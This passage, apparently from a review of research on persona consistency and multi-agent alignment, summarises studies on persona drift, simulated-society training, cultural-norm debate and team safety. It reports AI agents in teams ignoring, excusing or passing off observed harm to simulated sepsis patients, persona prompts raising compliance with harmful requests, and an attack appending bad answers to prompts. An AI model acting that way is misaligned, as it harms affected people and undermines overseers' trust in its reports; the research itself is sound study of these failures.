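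The main test used the same measure as the training, with new conversations but the same personas. The judge agreed with human raters on this measure 88% to 90% of the time for patients and students and 75% for open conversation. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the judge is probably as reliable as a single human rater. The larger limitation is that the reward treats identity as fixed, so a patient who improves for a good reason loses reward, as does a voter who is persuaded by a good argument. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that consistency is not a measure of ethical behaviour.

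### Longer conversations and justified changes

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student gets a summary of about 100. The student writes a reply, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next token given the full profile, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own conversations, it can learn to recover from small lapses. The table shows how well replies fitted the persona, out of 100, when agents had only the summary.

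| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |
| Reward for consistency, as in Abdulhai and colleagues | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Imitation of example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 |

Abdulhai and colleagues found that consistency stayed high in long conversations, but their agents had the detailed persona throughout. The advantage of OSPD also depends on length. On a separate benchmark of persona consistency, OSPD scored 3.49 out of 5 and the reward method scored 3.47. Most of the training characters came from novels. An interview could serve as the long profile of a real person, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

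Other methods change the conversation or the model's internal state. *SPASM* (2026) relabels the speakers in each agent's copy of the conversation so the agent is less likely to confuse its own role with its partner's. It measures drift by asking the agent the same questions about its persona before and during the conversation and comparing the meaning of the answers. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes training that pulls the model's internal representation of the persona back towards the character's correct response at every turn.

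These methods also treat departures from the original persona as errors. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) instead trains a system to decide whether to accept, postpone or ignore a change when new evidence about a persona appears. This suits simulations of persuasion better, but someone has to label which changes are justified, which is often what social scientists run simulations to find out.

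Training is also not always necessary. In the survey simulation of Atif and colleagues, personas without demographic details were more faithful from the start.

### Training models on simulated societies

Two early attempts at designer alignment used simulation as a source of training data. The first appeared in May 2023 as *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023). In the published version, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, placed 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid and gave them controversial questions. An agent answered, its neighbours rated and criticised the answer, and the agent revised it. Three such societies, running on different OpenAI models, produced 169,000 training examples. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages:

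1. It learned to prefer highly rated answers to poorly rated ones.
2. It learned to write the criticism.
3. It learned to turn a bad answer into criticism and a better answer.

Human raters scored the trained model 7.35 out of 10 on questions about helpfulness and harm, compared with 6.31 for a model that only imitated the good answers and 7.72 for ChatGPT. When the researchers attacked the models by adding a bad answer to the end of each question, the trained model scored 8.23 and the imitating model 3.49. Without the third stage, the score under attack was 6.59. The third stage consists of improving bad answers in the prompt, which is very similar to the attack, so the test is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

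The second attempt, MATRIX, needs only one model. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a request and then play up to four characters whom the answer might affect. The same model also checked whether each action was possible and decided which characters would learn of it. After at most 12 actions, it summarised the consequences, criticised its first answer and revised it. Once trained on the revised answers, the model no longer needed the simulation when responding to requests.

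With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained 30-billion-parameter model beat Liu and colleagues' model in 73% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. A 13-billion-parameter version also did better than GPT-4 in 875 human ratings. Those ratings concerned a dataset of harmful requests, so they show that people preferred how the model handled such requests, but not that it had better values in general.

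Both studies tested a single model answering a user, so neither shows whether the trained values would last in a group of agents. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes related work that simulated moral discussions and political debates. More recent methods act on the model's character. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model's parameters, because assigning a good character by prompt had given little protection. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its default assistant character. If the activity along this direction falls below a threshold, the method raises it to that threshold.

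### How one kind of training can undo the other

Holding a model near its default character is useful in a customer-service agent but would presumably weaken the portrayal of a simulated extremist. Yi and colleagues had already found that models play egoists and villains less faithfully than good characters. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) traces much of a similar gap to alignment training, which makes the words needed for an immoral character less likely. Raising the probability of those words as the model writes narrowed the gap without retraining. The paper's safety check covered only single utterances, so it would miss a character that gradually persuades its listeners.

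According to *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), earlier studies found that role-play training improves a model's adaptation to personas but weakens its safety under some conditions.

Drift can make an agent safer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with a persona at first answered more harmful requests than models without one. As conversations grew longer, the models with a persona refused more of these requests and came to resemble those without. A method that prevents drift might therefore preserve the unsafe behaviour along with the persona. The reward used by Abdulhai and colleagues has no separate safety term to counteract this.

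Two experiments suggest that mixing role-play into the training data can reduce the conflict. Pang and colleagues trained one version of their model only on harmless answers. It beat the original model 89.3% of the time when it answered directly, but only 21.4% of the time when it ran the social simulation first, probably because it had become worse at playing the characters. When the training data also included helpful answers and simulated scenes, the model won 95.6% of the time with the simulation.

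*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in training that rewards correct answers to math problems. This training lowered a model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06. When the researchers added a randomly chosen persona to each problem, the score rose to 3.41, and average accuracy on a harder set of problems was 47.1%, compared with 46.8% with ordinary training. Neither experiment tested characters whose values conflict with the developer's, where the conflict should be hardest to avoid.

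### Debate about cultural norms

Some questions about values have different right answers in different countries. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, the models had to say whether a character's behaviour followed the local norm, broke it or did neither. Two models answered, criticised each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided.

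The seven small models averaged 67% accuracy alone and 69% after reflecting on their own answers. When they debated in pairs with the larger model as judge, accuracy averaged 76.3% across all 21 possible pairs. But the judge scored 79.2% when it answered alone, and only two pairs beat that score. An operator who can run the judge would therefore usually get more accurate answers by using it alone. Debate did make the small models themselves more accurate in most pairs, so the judge was not the only source of the gain.

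Ki and colleagues compared cultures by dividing the accuracy for each group of countries by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, where the models did best. The average ratio was 0.960 for single models, 0.964 for the judge alone and 0.972 with debate. The ratio for Orthodox Europe, which was the lowest for single models, rose from 0.931 to 0.950 with debate.

Stating the relevant norm in the prompt had a larger effect, raising the small models' average accuracy from 49% to 67% and the ratio from 0.905 to 0.960. All the debates included the norm, so they mostly tested whether models could apply what they had just read. With only 30 to 40 stories per country, the results are also weak evidence about any single country.

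### Why teams acted less safely than single agents

Designer alignment can also fail when every agent in a group is well aligned on its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks, using five Claude models from Anthropic. In the software tasks, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message one another.

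One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for at least 95% of sepsis cases to be treated, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. Treating 27 patients, the fewest that could meet the 95% target, brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. The other task involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

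On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower in teams than as a single agent, while Sonnet 4.6's share was only 1 point lower. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's safety alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a new team.

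Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did see it fail patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the failure, excuse it or leave it to a colleague. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only a statistically insignificant 16% on the news task. A language model identified these behaviours from the logs. It was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments despite an instruction to quote evidence.

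### What made the teams safer

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over the original team, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3* |
| Safety lead | 26.4* | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2* | 5.3* |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8* | 8.5* |
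| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1* | 12.4* |

Group chat helped Mythos Preview considerably on the sepsis task but did not help Opus 4.6. The chat let agents mention problems but made no one responsible for solving them. Mutual critique was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, probably because each review covered one agent's part, while the dangerous failures appeared when the parts ran together. Telling every programmer on the sepsis task to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap either.

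The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's code. This role made testing and repair more common. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly affected testing but seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the work. These different effects may explain why only the combination worked reliably across both tasks. In the consulting tasks, where an LLM judge scored the ethics of business proposals, the combination also worked best with Opus 4.1.

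A program with a higher safety score is not always better. Treating every patient would catch all cases of sepsis, at an average cost of $4,000. The combination made teams more cautious than single agents on this task. The study uses the single agent's choice as the standard, but an operator might reasonably prefer a different balance.

All these tasks were software or consulting work, so nobody knows whether the remedies would work in social simulations. A safety lead that can rewrite other agents' statements could remove the disagreements a simulation is supposed to reproduce. A lead that checks only the agents' real-world actions, such as sending emails, would interfere less with their personas, but this is also untested.

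### Placing resistant models at influential points

Another proposal, still untested, is to put the least susceptible models where they influence the most agents. This could help because susceptibility differs between models and a push has more influence at a central position. Researchers could test the idea with Liu and colleagues' ValueFlow framework, which represents a discussion as a network in which each point is a single call to a model and later rounds add more points. They could change the model at one point, keep the rest of the network the same, and measure how far a planted value spreads.

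Putting a resistant agent at the center of a network has an uncertain benefit because an agent's susceptibility poorly predicted how the whole network responded. A central agent that resists harmful influence may also resist justified correction, and it would pass its default values on to every agent that reads its messages. In a simulation, the best-connected person might also be unrealistically stubborn.
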